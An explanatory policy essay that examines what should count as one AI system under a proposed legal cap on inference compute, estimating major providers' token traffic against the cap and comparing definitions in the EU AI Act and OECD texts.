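# What counts as one AI system under a cap on inference compute

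## What an inference cap limits, and why it must say what counts as one system

An inference cap is a legal limit on how fast one AI system may compute while it is running. Its advocates hope to keep any single AI from becoming too powerful, or acting too quickly, for people to control. It resembles a speed limit, but is harder to apply because it is less clear what counts as one AI system than what counts as one car.

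Suppose a company runs one language model in a data centre. A schoolchild asks it why the sky is blue while a research firm uses it to run a thousand AI agents, which message one another and divide up the work on a single project. Some of the firm's requests run on the same chips as the child's. There is one AI system if the model is the system, two if the child's chat and the firm's project each count as one, and a thousand and one if every conversation counts separately. A limit on each system's speed would restrict different things under each definition, and few people have written about which definition a law should use.

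### Training, inference and the units of computing

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. During training, a computer adjusts the weights over and over until the model does well at predicting text and at other tasks. Running the finished model to produce outputs is called inference. Developers can improve a model's performance by using more compute at either stage. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* compares more training to a sharper intuition, and more inference to slower, more methodical thinking.

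Engineers count computing work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic on two numbers, and computing speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The word "compute" can mean either, depending on context, as the legal analysis *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* warns. Training rules usually limit total work, whereas an inference cap limits speed, so a system under the cap may run for years as long as it stays within the speed limit.

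Models read and write text in tokens, which are pieces of about three quarters of an English word. Each token takes about two FLOP per active parameter, meaning each weight the model uses on that token. For example, a model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. Writing 50 tokens a second for one user therefore takes about 10^13 FLOP/s, not counting the text the model reads.

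A session is one user's continuous exchange with the model, and the model takes into account only the text in that session. An agent is a model that runs in a loop, plans, uses tools and acts over many steps. Agents can start other agents, and an agent tree is an agent together with all the agents it starts and directs, whether directly or through other agents. A provider's fleet is the chips on which it runs its models for all its customers. To keep the chips busy, the provider processes requests from unrelated customers together in batches, so a schoolchild and a research firm can share a chip.

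### Aguirre's two caps

The most specific proposal for an inference cap comes from Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. In his essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that governments should prevent the creation of superintelligence and of autonomous general AI that matches or exceeds people. The policy chapter, *How to not build AGI*, proposes two hard limits, with starting values that governments could adjust. The total compute used to produce any AI output, including training, could not exceed 10^27 FLOP, and no system could run faster than 10^20 FLOP/s. Companies would report every model above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s to a regulator, at first through good-faith quarterly estimates and eventually with a cryptographic certificate attached to each output.

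Aguirre equates 10^18 FLOP/s with roughly a thousand H100s, the Nvidia chip then in common use, or a hundred of the newer B200s. The cap is a hundred times higher, or about 100,000 H100s. In the illustration above, the research firm's thousand agents together run at 10^16 FLOP/s, a ten-thousandth of the cap, so reaching it would take ten million such agents running at once. Under the risk tiers in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, governments would prohibit any model above either cap until an international agreement raised the limit.

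Aguirre's plan sets a hard number instead of testing how dangerous a system is. The plan depends on an agreement that includes at least the United States and China, and he wants each side to be able to check the other. Capability is hard to define and harder to predict, but computation, he writes, can be audited "with relatively little ambiguity once good rules for doing so are developed." The hardware also depends on a few companies. ASML alone makes the machines that etch advanced AI chips, TSMC manufactures the vast majority of the chips, and only a few companies design them. Chips can carry security features like those in phones, so a remote "governor" could license a set amount of computation at a time, restrict which other chips a chip may connect to, or hold a model below a set speed. A handful of large companies would have to cooperate, but Aguirre thinks their oversight could be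 limited to telemetry, with no access to data or models.

This argument works much better for training than for inference. A large training run is one job on one connected cluster, so a regulator who has found and metered the chips has nearly measured the run. Metering a fleet that serves customers gives only the total compute. Records of how much each chip computed cannot distinguish a million strangers each asking a question from one project with a million agents. To tell them apart, someone has to know whose sessions they are and what passes between them, which is more than Aguirre wants the overseer to see. Inference oversight would therefore depend heavily on the "good rules" in his sentence.

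Aguirre concedes that the cap is a blunt tool, because computation stands in for capability and capability for risk. He doubts that it would stop an AI powerful enough to disrupt society unless it were set quite low, so he adds strict liability and licensing. The same chip performance has cost about 30% less each year, so a fixed limit would reach ever smaller clusters and eventually perhaps single processors. Algorithms have improved too, and Aguirre cites a finding that the computation needed for a given level of image recognition has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. If language models followed that curve, a regulator would have to cut the cap tenfold about every two and a half years just to hold capability in place, and he admits that a compute limit would then not be useful for very long. He also expects resistance over privacy and surveillance, and grants that at the level of a country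 the scheme looks a lot like nationalising computation.

Aguirre's list of drawbacks doesn't address what the 10^20 FLOP/s limit applies to. When he introduces the idea, it applies to "an AI system (of connected neural networks and other software)". In his list of provisions it applies to "AI model outputs", and the reporting duty covers "models". These are equivalent for a laboratory running one copy of one model, but not for the company that serves both the schoolchild and the research firm. "Connected" might mean that agents exchange messages, that sessions share chips, or only that they share weights. Aguirre's appendix gives a formal definition, which traces every computation that could have changed an output. It then offers a shortcut for a model running at a steady rate, which is to use roughly the speed of the whole cluster. Read literally, the shortcut treats everyone the cluster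 is serving as part of one system.

### Plans that stop short of limiting inference

Other plans to restrict AI mostly leave running models alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt work towards superintelligence. The treaty would still allow existing models to be run, but would have states ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models above 10^23. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval from inspectors. Every cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, would have to sit in a monitored facility, where one of the first things to establish is whether the chips are training a new model or running an old one.

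Scher and colleagues chose this on purpose. They want to stop before anyone trains a dangerous model, because a model that could do catastrophic harm merely by running would force governments to control inference too, and such controls "would require more invasive measures." They also acknowledge that the choice may not last. They count a future method that makes much better use of inference among the major risks to their agreement, and they read OpenAI's o-series, models that reason at length before answering, as an early sign of the shift.

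Their article of definitions has twenty entries, including AI, FLOP, training run and chip cluster, but none for a single running system. The closest is the rule for clusters, which counts chips as one networked cluster if they are in the same place, if data can move between the machines at more than 25 gigabits per second, or if somebody has networked them to perform workloads together. But that rule only covers which hardware to add together. The research firm could spread its agents over ten clusters in ten cities, and any one of those clusters could be serving thousands of other customers.

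*A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, aims to hold off the risk of human extinction from AI for at least twenty years. Aguirre, who endorses the plan, describes it as more centralised than his own proposal, with a single international body taking over all frontier development under categorical prohibitions. One measure applies to models already in use. According to a commenter on the forum LessWrong, a compute provider or developer can be called upon to shut a model down in an emergency, though the commenter wondered whether companies would be slow to do so when it would hurt them. "The model" is a good unit for a shutdown, which is meant to stop every copy at once. A speed limit needs a smaller unit, because the speed of one session and the speed of all sessions can differ by a factor of millions.

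Two other proposals also target development. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a draft treaty co-written by Andrea Miotti, would ban the development of AI systems above a set amount of compute. *How to pace the US frontier* (AI Futures Project, 2026) is about controlling when developers may build AIs above a given level of capability.

### The law in late 2026

Statutes and regulations have followed the same pattern. In *Beyond Training* (September 2026), Samar Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, reviewed the main threshold regimes, those of the EU, the United States and Britain, and found that all three attach their duties to training compute and none to inference. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. A United States executive order required reports on models above 10^26 FLOP until it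 was revoked. Britain has an emerging code without statutory force. Other regimes exist, but most discussion of thresholds focuses on these three. The best-known agreement since then, the White House Accord that six technology companies signed on 29 September, does not change the law. Mint reports that President Trump called it "morally binding", as opposed to legally enforceable.

Ansari thinks the omission matters more each year, because capability increasingly comes from what happens after training. Models do better when they reason for longer or make many attempts at a problem. Tools and memory turn ordinary models into powerful agents, and compression lets small models do on consumer hardware what once took a data centre. He suggests, as an example, that an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in one that samples and reasons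 at length. A developer could then stay under every threshold in the review and make up the difference with compute at run time. Ansari also agrees with the MIRI team that closing this gap would affect users' privacy, since monitoring individual queries raises privacy concerns that monitoring a training run does not.

### A limit that avoids the counting question

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, proposed a different kind of limit. He wants developers to agree on common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not to cross them until methods for understanding and monitoring AI reach a concrete milestone. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that he named neither a first limit nor a date. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, backed him.

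Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. The tester takes a body of text, notes the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and averages the logarithms of those probabilities. Reversing the sign of that average gives the log-perplexity, and lower is better. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI's figure fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between roughly 0.68 and 0.7. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the right token has risen from about 37% to more than 45%, and his range corresponds to about 50%.

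A limit on perplexity could appeal to lawmakers because perplexity is a property of the weights. A model has the same score whether it serves one person or a billion, so nobody has to decide which sessions to add together. However, Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic, a rival developer, splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token and would make its models look closer to any shared limit. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this is not hard. A commenter, Zach Stein-Perlman, suspects that a developer could worsen the score on purpose while losing very little of the ability that matters, and adds that a limit on the first stage of training leaves the later stages unrestricted.

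Pachocki himself raises the most serious objection to perplexity limits as a way to control inference. In the list of weaknesses that Mint's *What is perplexity metric* reproduces, he says that step-by-step reasoning drastically increases capabilities without reducing perplexity at all. A model has the same perplexity score whether it is chatting with a schoolchild or running as a thousand agents. Perplexity limits avoid the question of what counts as one system only because they do not limit what happens when a model runs. Anyone who wants to limit that has to decide what counts as one system.

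### Counting too much and counting too little

The illustrative model uses 10^13 FLOP/s for each session. If Aguirre's cap of 10^20 FLOP/s applied to the total for everything running on the same weights, a chat service answering twelve million people at once would use 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s and break the law, even though its users have nothing to do with one another. The provider would have to slow everyone down or turn people away, which would make nobody safer.

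If the law treats each session as a separate system, a single customer could legally set twelve million agents to work on one project, with a shared plan and constant communication between them. The cap exists to prevent this sort of project, but each agent would use only one ten-millionth of the compute allowed.

The chat service and the twelve million agents can use the same weights, the same chips and the same 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s, and changing the size of the cap does not separate them. If the law adds up all the compute used to run the same weights, a cap high enough to allow the chat service also allows the agents. If it counts each session separately, a cap low enough to stop one of the agents also stops the schoolchild's session.

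## How mass services compare in size with the proposed caps

The chat service with twelve million simultaneous users is an invented example, but Google already handles traffic of that size. On 28 October 2026 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced that the APIs through which other companies' software uses Google's own models were processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute. That traffic had grown 40% in a quarter and more than fourfold in a year, according to the statement, which is reproduced in Search Engine Roundtable (2026).

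### Google's traffic in FLOP/s

Google gives no figure in FLOP/s, so any comparison with Aguirre's cap has to start from tokens. Each active parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which is where the figure of two FLOP comes from. The estimate is then

FLOP/s = tokens per second × 2 × active parameters.

Thirty-two billion tokens a minute is about 5.3 × 10^8 a second. If a model with 100 billion active parameters handled all of them, it would use 5.3 × 10^8 × 2 × 10^11, or about 1.07 × 10^20 FLOP/s, slightly more than Aguirre's cap of 10^20. The same traffic would take about half the cap with 50 billion active parameters and nearly eleven times the cap with a trillion. The 100-billion model is an illustration, since Google doesn't publish the sizes of its models.

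The APIs are only part of Google's traffic. In *I/O 2026*, his talk at the company's developer conference in May, Pichai (2026) said Google was processing over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month across all its products, including Search. That is about 1.2 billion tokens a second, or 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP/s on the 100-billion model. He put the 2024 total at 9.7 trillion tokens a month, which would have needed about 7 × 10^17 FLOP/s on the same model, less than Aguirre's reporting line of 10^18. The 2025 total of 480 trillion comes to a little over a third of the cap. If the law counts all of this traffic as one system, Google went from below the reporting line to more than double the cap in two years.

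Between July and October 2026, the API traffic alone passed 30 billion tokens a minute, the point at which the 100-billion model reaches the cap. The growth came from more customers or from existing ones sending more text, and no customer had to do anything new.

OpenAI is harder to place, because there seems to be no public count of its tokens as broad and recent as Google's. It would reach the cap on the 100-billion model at the same 30 billion tokens a minute, or about 1.3 quadrillion a month. *There Will Never Be Enough Compute*, by the blogger mithils3, cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that world demand for inference is about 4 billion tokens a second. Subtracting Google's 1.2 billion leaves 2.8 billion for everyone else, and OpenAI would reach the cap with about 18% of that. The two figures may not count tokens in the same way, so this shows only that OpenAI could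 plausibly be at the cap.

### Why the estimate is rough

Models process far more input tokens than they generate as output. According to mithils3, Epoch AI's figures are about 6,000 input tokens and 800 output tokens for an average query, and 25,000 and 1,000 for a typical agent request. Processing an input token for the first time takes about as much arithmetic as generating an output token. But an agent sends largely the same text again at every step, and providers can store the intermediate results and reuse them. This is called caching, and cached input takes far less compute. If, for illustration, 80% of an agent's input is cached and takes no compute, the model does full work on only 5,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens out of every 26,000, and the estimate falls to 23% of its earlier value. If all of Google's API traffic were like that, it would use about a quarter of the cap.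 Pichai doesn't say whether his total includes cached input, or how much of it is cached.

Google also runs several models at once, and the cheaper ones probably have fewer active parameters. Using several models affects the number of systems counted as well as the compute estimate. If a rule adds up all the compute used by the same weights, traffic spread evenly over ten models of equal size counts as ten systems, each at about a tenth of the cap. If the rule adds up the whole fleet instead, the same traffic counts as one system just over the cap.

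A third difficulty is that chips do useful arithmetic at only part of their rated speed. Well-tuned workloads typically reach 35 to 50% of it and poorly tuned ones 10 to 20%. Writing output is especially slow, because the model produces one token at a time and the chip spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. Partly for this reason, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* models reading input and writing output separately when it estimates how many tokens the world's chips could produce.

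It matters whether a regulator measures arithmetic or hardware. The formula counts arithmetic, whereas Aguirre's shortcut for a model running at a steady rate counts the rated speed of the whole cluster. To do 1.07 × 10^20 FLOP/s of arithmetic at half of rated speed, Google would need chips rated at over 2 × 10^20. At a tenth of rated speed it would need over 10^21, so the same service could be at the cap by one measure and ten times over it by the other. The rating also depends on numerical precision, which can change performance by a factor of ten or more, according to Keep the Future Human's *Key aspects of how modern general AI systems are made*. Aguirre suggests standardising on 16-bit arithmetic for that reason.

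A monthly or hourly total gives only an average rate, but a speed limit applies at every moment. Traffic at busy times must be higher than the average, though Google's figures don't show by how much.

If we consider only the model sizes and the caching example, Google's APIs could use anywhere from about an eighth of the cap to nearly eleven times the cap. This range is wide, but it shows that the largest services and the proposed cap are broadly the same size.

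### A doubtful figure for GPT-4

Aguirre's own conversion from tokens to FLOP disagrees badly with the formula. A footnote in the same chapter gives 560 TFLOP, or 5.6 × 10^14 FLOP, for each token that the original GPT-4 produced. Dividing by two, as the formula implies, gives 280 trillion active parameters. But the chapter describes the models of the time as having "up to trillions of model weights" in total, so GPT-4 would have had to use perhaps a hundred times more weights on every token than it contained.

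The most likely explanation is a unit error. A figure of 560 GFLOP per token, a thousand times smaller, would imply 280 billion active parameters, which is plausible for a large model from 2023, though OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size.

Aguirre estimates that a model needs about seven tokens a second to keep up with human thought, and concludes that matching a person's speed with text takes 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. At 560 TFLOP per token, a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s allows about 25,000 copies of GPT-4 running at human speed, roughly the staff of a large company. At 560 GFLOP per token, it allows 25 million, more like the workforce of a large country.

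The next figure in the chapter may contain the same mistake. Aguirre estimates that o3, one of OpenAI's o-series models, probably spent 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP on each puzzle in a test called ARC-AGI. People solve the puzzles in 10 to 100 seconds, so he puts the speed needed to match them at about 10^20 FLOP/s, the same as the cap. But at 560 GFLOP per token, 10^21 FLOP is enough for 1.8 billion tokens, or well over a billion words of reasoning about one puzzle. If this estimate is also a thousand times too high, o3 would have needed only about 10^17 FLOP/s. The cap would then allow about a thousand strong reasoning systems working as fast as a person, rather than the one that Aguirre's figures imply.

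The gap between the chapter and the formula has a different explanation for Llama 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters. The same footnote cites an Nvidia brochure for its figure of 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s at human speed, while the formula gives about 6 × 10^12, some fifty times less. The brochure figure may reflect the rated speed of the chips that serve the model rather than the arithmetic they do.

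### How many streams fit under the cap

For a model with 100 billion active parameters, the cap allows ten million streams of 50 tokens a second, and the reporting threshold is reached at a hundred thousand. With a trillion active parameters, those figures fall to one million and ten thousand.

The best public figure for a large group of agents comes from Anthropic. In September 2026 the company released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers its oversight of its own agents, among other topics. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives the number as over 30,000.

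If each of them wrote 50 tokens a second continuously on the 100-billion model, together they would use 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which is 0.3% of the cap and less than a third of the reporting line. Their speed alone would not require Anthropic to file a report. But Aguirre's reporting duty also covers any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and Keep the Future Human estimates that training models like Claude takes 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, so the model they run on might still need a report.

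This estimate leaves out the text that the agents read. If they read 25,000 tokens for every 1,000 they write, and nothing is cached, the total rises 26-fold to about 8 × 10^18 FLOP/s, or 8% of the cap. On a trillion-parameter model it would be 78%. But these assumptions are deliberately extreme, and the agents are probably much less busy. Mint reports that Anthropic's monitoring system analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August. If those came from the same 30,000 agents, each one made a decision about every 80 seconds. At 1,000 tokens per decision, an agent would write about 12 tokens a second, a quarter of the assumed speed, and read correspondingly less.

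Google's engineering work provides a check because its token count is public. Pichai said in May that Google was processing more than three trillion tokens a day in its internal AI developer tools, up from half a trillion in March. On the 100-billion model, that is about 7 × 10^18 FLOP/s, or 7% of the cap, without allowing for caching. He also said that top companies were each processing about a trillion tokens a day, or 2.3% of the cap.

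The table gives each workload as a share of the 10^20 FLOP/s cap, for three sizes of model. It counts every token in full, as though nothing were cached, except that for Anthropic's agents it counts only the tokens they write.

| Workload | Tokens per second | 50 billion active parameters | 100 billion | 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Google products, May 2026 | 1.2 billion | 120% | 240% | 2,400% |
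| Google's APIs, October 2026 | 530 million | 53% | 107% | 1,070% |
| Google's internal developer tools, May 2026 | 35 million | 3.5% | 7% | 69% |
| One top company, May 2026 | 12 million | 1.2% | 2.3% | 23% |
| Anthropic's 30,000 agents, August 2026 | 1.5 million | 0.15% | 0.3% | 3% |

At the proposed level, whether a whole service is lawful depends on what counts as one system. If everything on a provider's fleet is one system, Google is probably over the cap already, and the APIs alone may be. If the unit is a session, an agent tree or a customer's account, nothing in the table comes close to the cap unless the models are very large.

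That could change. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario published in 2025, describes a leading company running about a million copies of a superintelligent AI by the end of 2027, using 6% of its compute. Each copy runs at 500 words a second, or about 670 tokens, so on the model with 100 billion active parameters the million copies would use 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP/s. Aguirre wants to prevent this sort of project, and it would exceed his cap by about a third if the law counted all the copies together. Counted the same way, it would be under the cap if the model had half as many active parameters.

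### What a cap a hundred times lower would do

Aguirre's appendix would let an international agency lower the cap as algorithms improve. At the rate of improvement he cites for image recognition, a hundredfold cut would offset about five years of progress. That cut would take the cap from 10^20 to 10^18 FLOP/s, which is his current reporting threshold.

On the 100-billion model, Google's APIs would be about a hundred times over that cap, and a fleet rule would rule out services a hundredth of their size. Counting by customer would no longer be harmless either, because the top company, which uses a trillion tokens a day, would be at 2.3 times the limit, even though its tokens may come from thousands of employees and products that have no contact with one another.

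A cap on smaller units would begin to have some effect. Anthropic's 30,000 agents would use 30% of the lower cap if only their output counted, and nearly eight times that cap if they also processed all their input at the pace assumed above, with no caching. Whether such a group was lawful would depend on how much of its input was cached and on whether the 30,000 agents were one agent tree or thousands of separate ones. Counting only output, the research firm's thousand agents would use 1% of the lower cap, and a single conversation would use a thousandth of one per cent.

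Aguirre's plan also includes a lower compute threshold for liability, not a limit on speed. Under its appendix, developers who train and run a model below this threshold could avoid strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it wasn't careless. The threshold would be at least ten times lower than the caps, or at most 10^19 FLOP/s for inference, and developers would have to give a credible estimate of their model's maximum rate. With a threshold of 10^19 FLOP/s, a service running the 100-billion-parameter model would lose this protection at three billion tokens a minute if all its users counted as one system, and Google's APIs handle more than ten times that.

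The traffic and the cap are also moving in opposite directions. Google's API traffic has quadrupled in a year. If it kept quadrupling annually, if each token still took the same number of FLOP, and if a regulator cut the cap by a factor of 2.5 each year to keep up with better algorithms, the ratio of the service's compute to the cap would grow tenfold every year. Either trend could end, but a regulator who counted the whole fleet as one system today, with a cap just high enough to let Google operate, would have to revisit that choice within months.

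## Model and system in the EU AI Act and the OECD definition

Anyone drafting an inference cap would probably look first at how existing laws define an AI system. The best-known definition is in the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, and its wording comes largely from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. Regulators use these definitions to decide whether software is AI. The definitions give no way to count how many AI systems are running at a given moment, because their drafters had no reason to ask.

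### The terms in the Act

*Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines an AI system as "a machine-based system that is designed to ...". The system may adapt after release, and it infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, such as predictions, text or decisions, "that can influence physical or virtual environments".

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can do a wide range of tasks competently and can be built into many different products. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Article 3(66) defines a general-purpose AI system as an AI system that is based on such a model and can serve many purposes, either directly or as part of other AI systems.

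Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs that open the Act, distinguishes models from systems. A model is an essential component of a system, but it needs further components, "such as for example a user interface", to become one (quoted in Sun, Parker and colleagues, *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, 2026). This makes "system" the more useful word for an inference cap. A model uses no compute until someone connects it to a program that feeds it text and collects the answers, and by then it is arguably a system.

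The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divides the definition into seven elements: a machine, some autonomy, possible adaptiveness, objectives, inference, outputs, and an effect on an environment. One schoolchild's chat, a service handling twelve million chats, and the research firm's group of agents each have all seven. The Commission includes processors, memory and networking in the "machine", but doesn't explain whether sharing processors makes two services one system.

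A general-purpose AI system can also be part of another AI system. If an agent tree is a system and so is each agent in it, a cap on "any AI system" would apply at both levels, and the tree's larger total would determine whether the project was legal. The definition does not specify the level at which to stop adding compute.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They are also poorly suited to a speed limit. The European Commission treats building a system as part of its life, so a system exists whether or not it is running. The Commission also warns against applying the definition mechanically, because each system has to be assessed on its own characteristics, but the certificates in Aguirre's plan would need a rule that a computer can apply by itself.

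Disputes about the definition tend to concern which software it covers. Poretschkin (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, discusses credit scoring, where lenders often use logistic regression, a simple statistical method. Industry representatives have doubted that this counts as AI, and the guidelines left companies and regulators unsure. Poretschkin proposes grading software by how far data shaped its logic, from fixed rules at level 0 to neural networks at level 4. This could settle which software the Act covers, but it would not help count systems, because a language model is at level 4 however many copies of it are running.

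### The OECD definition

The OECD adopted its principles on AI in 2019, and its member countries approved a revised definition of an AI system in November 2023. According to a short OECD article on the changes, the new definition no longer describes objectives as "human-defined" because a model like ChatGPT acquires its objectives partly by imitating human text and partly from human feedback. It also adds "content" to the list of outputs so that generative AI clearly qualifies.

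The OECD's 2019 text described AI systems as designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy. The OECD worried that this "might be read as describing a single system" whose autonomy changes over time, when it meant that some systems have more autonomy than others. The revised sentence therefore begins "Different AI systems". The EU's text still uses the 2019 phrase, but in the singular. The OECD's new wording clarifies what varies, but it doesn't explain what makes something two systems rather than one.

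The OECD (2024) followed with an explanatory memorandum, which says the definition is meant to articulate "what is considered to be an AI system, for purposes of the recommendation". According to Sun and colleagues, the memorandum acknowledges that people interpret the word "model" in different ways and deliberately leaves liability to each country's law. That is reasonable for a voluntary statement of principles, but a legal limit with penalties needs to define the term and assign liability.

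Other sources may not offer a better definition, because much of the world uses versions of this one. Sun and colleagues searched three academic databases for papers since 2012 that define an AI model or an AI system, screened 896 and kept 37. They also searched more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents by hand. Most of the official definitions trace back to the OECD, which drew on a standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. NIST, the American standards agency, adapted its definition from the OECD's, and the OECD took the EU's draft law into account when it revised its definition in 2023. The material is mostly English-language and European, so the study may have missed approaches from other legal traditions.

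Sun and colleagues also propose a clearer distinction between model and system. A model is the trained parameters and their architecture, which specifies how to compute with them. A system is one or more models, an interface that takes inputs from an environment and delivers outputs to it, and the configuration that connects these and any other components. In a chatbot, they assign the weights to the model, along with any adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that fine-tuning produces. A database of documents that the chatbot searches can belong to the system, but not to the model.

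They exclude the user's prompt from both the model and the system. They also exclude activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing a prompt, because these are temporary. An inference cap, however, would measure the work of producing them. Two people's sessions with the same chatbot may differ only in their prompts and activations, in which case every component of the system is the same for both. The list of components therefore doesn't determine whether the sessions are one system or two copies of it, just as a library may own ten copies of one novel.

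### When a modified model counts as a new one

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are also non-binding, include a rule for when a model stops being the same model. Under the guidelines, a model usually counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. A model that can only play chess doesn't qualify, even if its training took 10^24 FLOP.

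Whether a changed model counts as a new one depends on who changes it. Further training by the original developer, including fine-tuning, never creates a new model, according to Orrick's law firm summary, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). Another company may become the provider of a new model if its modification significantly changes the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains that using more than a third of the original training compute for the modification indicates such a change. If the company can't find out or estimate the original training compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*.

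These thresholds are high. To turn a model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP into a new one, a company would need to use more than 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. Sun and colleagues doubt that compute is the right measure, because a little fine-tuning can remove a model's safety guardrails while a long training run may change much less.

Suppose an inference cap added up all the compute used to run one "model" in this sense. If Google spread its API traffic over ten models it had fine-tuned from the same original, they would legally be one model, and their compute would still count together. The total would usually also include customers' own fine-tuned versions and fine-tuned copies of published weights.

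This would at least prevent a provider from avoiding the cap by releasing the same model under ten names. The Act has a comparable concept for systems, substantial modification, which covers certain unplanned changes after release. Both rules concern whether a product is still the same after a change, but they don't help decide whether two sessions running at the same time belong to one system.

### ChatGPT, an insurer's assistant and a mixed group of agents

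In 2023 Italy's data protection authority temporarily restricted ChatGPT. It didn't need to know how many systems ChatGPT was, because its order covered the whole service in Italy. A cap on inference compute does depend on that number. OpenAI offers ChatGPT under one name, so it is most naturally read as one system, and with the twelve million simultaneous sessions of the earlier example it would break Aguirre's cap. But a system includes its interface and configuration, so OpenAI could argue that the website, the phone app and the voice service are three systems. With equal traffic, each would run at 40% of the cap and comply, without any change to users' sessions.

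Suppose an insurer builds a claims assistant that sends requests through an API to a vendor's model. Under Article 3(68) the insurer is a downstream provider, meaning a company that integrates a model into its own system. Sun and colleagues would consider its duties separately from those of the model's provider. That seems right, and it keeps the insurer's claims separate from the schoolchild's homework. But the computing happens on the vendor's fleet, and the definition includes no method for calculating the insurer's share.

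The vendor may also provide an AI system of its own, since an API can come with safety filters and other software, and a general-purpose AI system can be one that customers build into their products. The vendor's system would then be a component of thousands of customers' systems. Both ways of drawing the boundary fit the Act. On the earlier estimates, Google's APIs would slightly exceed the cap if counted as one system, while each customer's own system would be far below it.

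The definition works better for a group of agents built from several vendors' models. Suppose an engineering firm runs 15 million agents on one project, a third of them on each of three vendors' models, and each agent uses 10^13 FLOP/s. Each vendor sees 5 × 10^19 FLOP/s, half the cap, but the project uses 1.5 × 10^20. Sun and colleagues allow a system to contain several models, and they classify agents, together with their memory and planning software, as systems. If the firm wrote one program that connects all 15 million agents, it would have one system that exceeds the cap.

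The answer is much less clear if the firm connects its agents loosely, for example by running them in separate programs that exchange messages through a shared folder. Each program could be a separate system, and the other programs could be part of the "virtual environment" that its outputs influence. The Act's definition of foreseeable misuse refers to a system's "interaction with other systems, including other AI systems", so two systems can affect each other and still count as separate systems.

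Sun and colleagues leave open whether even an agent's tools are part of its system. Similarly, an agent started by another agent could be a component of that agent's system or part of the system's surroundings. If it is a component, the cap applies to the whole project. Otherwise, the cap applies to each agent separately, and the firm could start as many agents as it liked.

### Separating systems by purpose and provider

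A defender of the Act could reply that it already provides a way to tell systems on the market apart, by their provider and intended purpose. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has someone else develop it, and supplies it under their own name. The intended purpose is the use that the provider specifies in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. ChatGPT and the insurer's assistant differ in both. A regulator could check these facts without reading anyone's conversations, which would ease the privacy problem with overseeing inference.

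Courts already look at who built and configured a system when they assign responsibility. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app that used another company's language model, of producing obscene materials for profit. According to Sun and colleagues, the developers argued that the ability to write such material came from the model. The court focused on the prompts, safety settings and interaction design the developers had chosen. Under the EU's guidelines, if a consortium builds a general-purpose model, the provider is typically the consortium's coordinator but may be the consortium itself, according to Freshfields.

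Provider identity does help with companies like the insurer. If each customer that builds its own product is a separate provider with a separate system, a cloud service doesn't exceed the cap just because it has many business customers.

It works less well for the schoolchild and the research firm. If the firm runs its thousand agents in a vendor's ready-made product, the vendor is the provider and the firm is a deployer, the Act's term for someone who uses a system under their own authority. The firm's agents then belong to the same system as the schoolchild's chat, if both use the same product. If the firm instead writes its own agent program, calls the model through an API and uses the program in the EU, it puts its own system into service and becomes a provider. The model, the chips and the project could be the same in both cases. The cases differ in who wrote the software around the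 model, which has little to do with how powerful the group of agents is.

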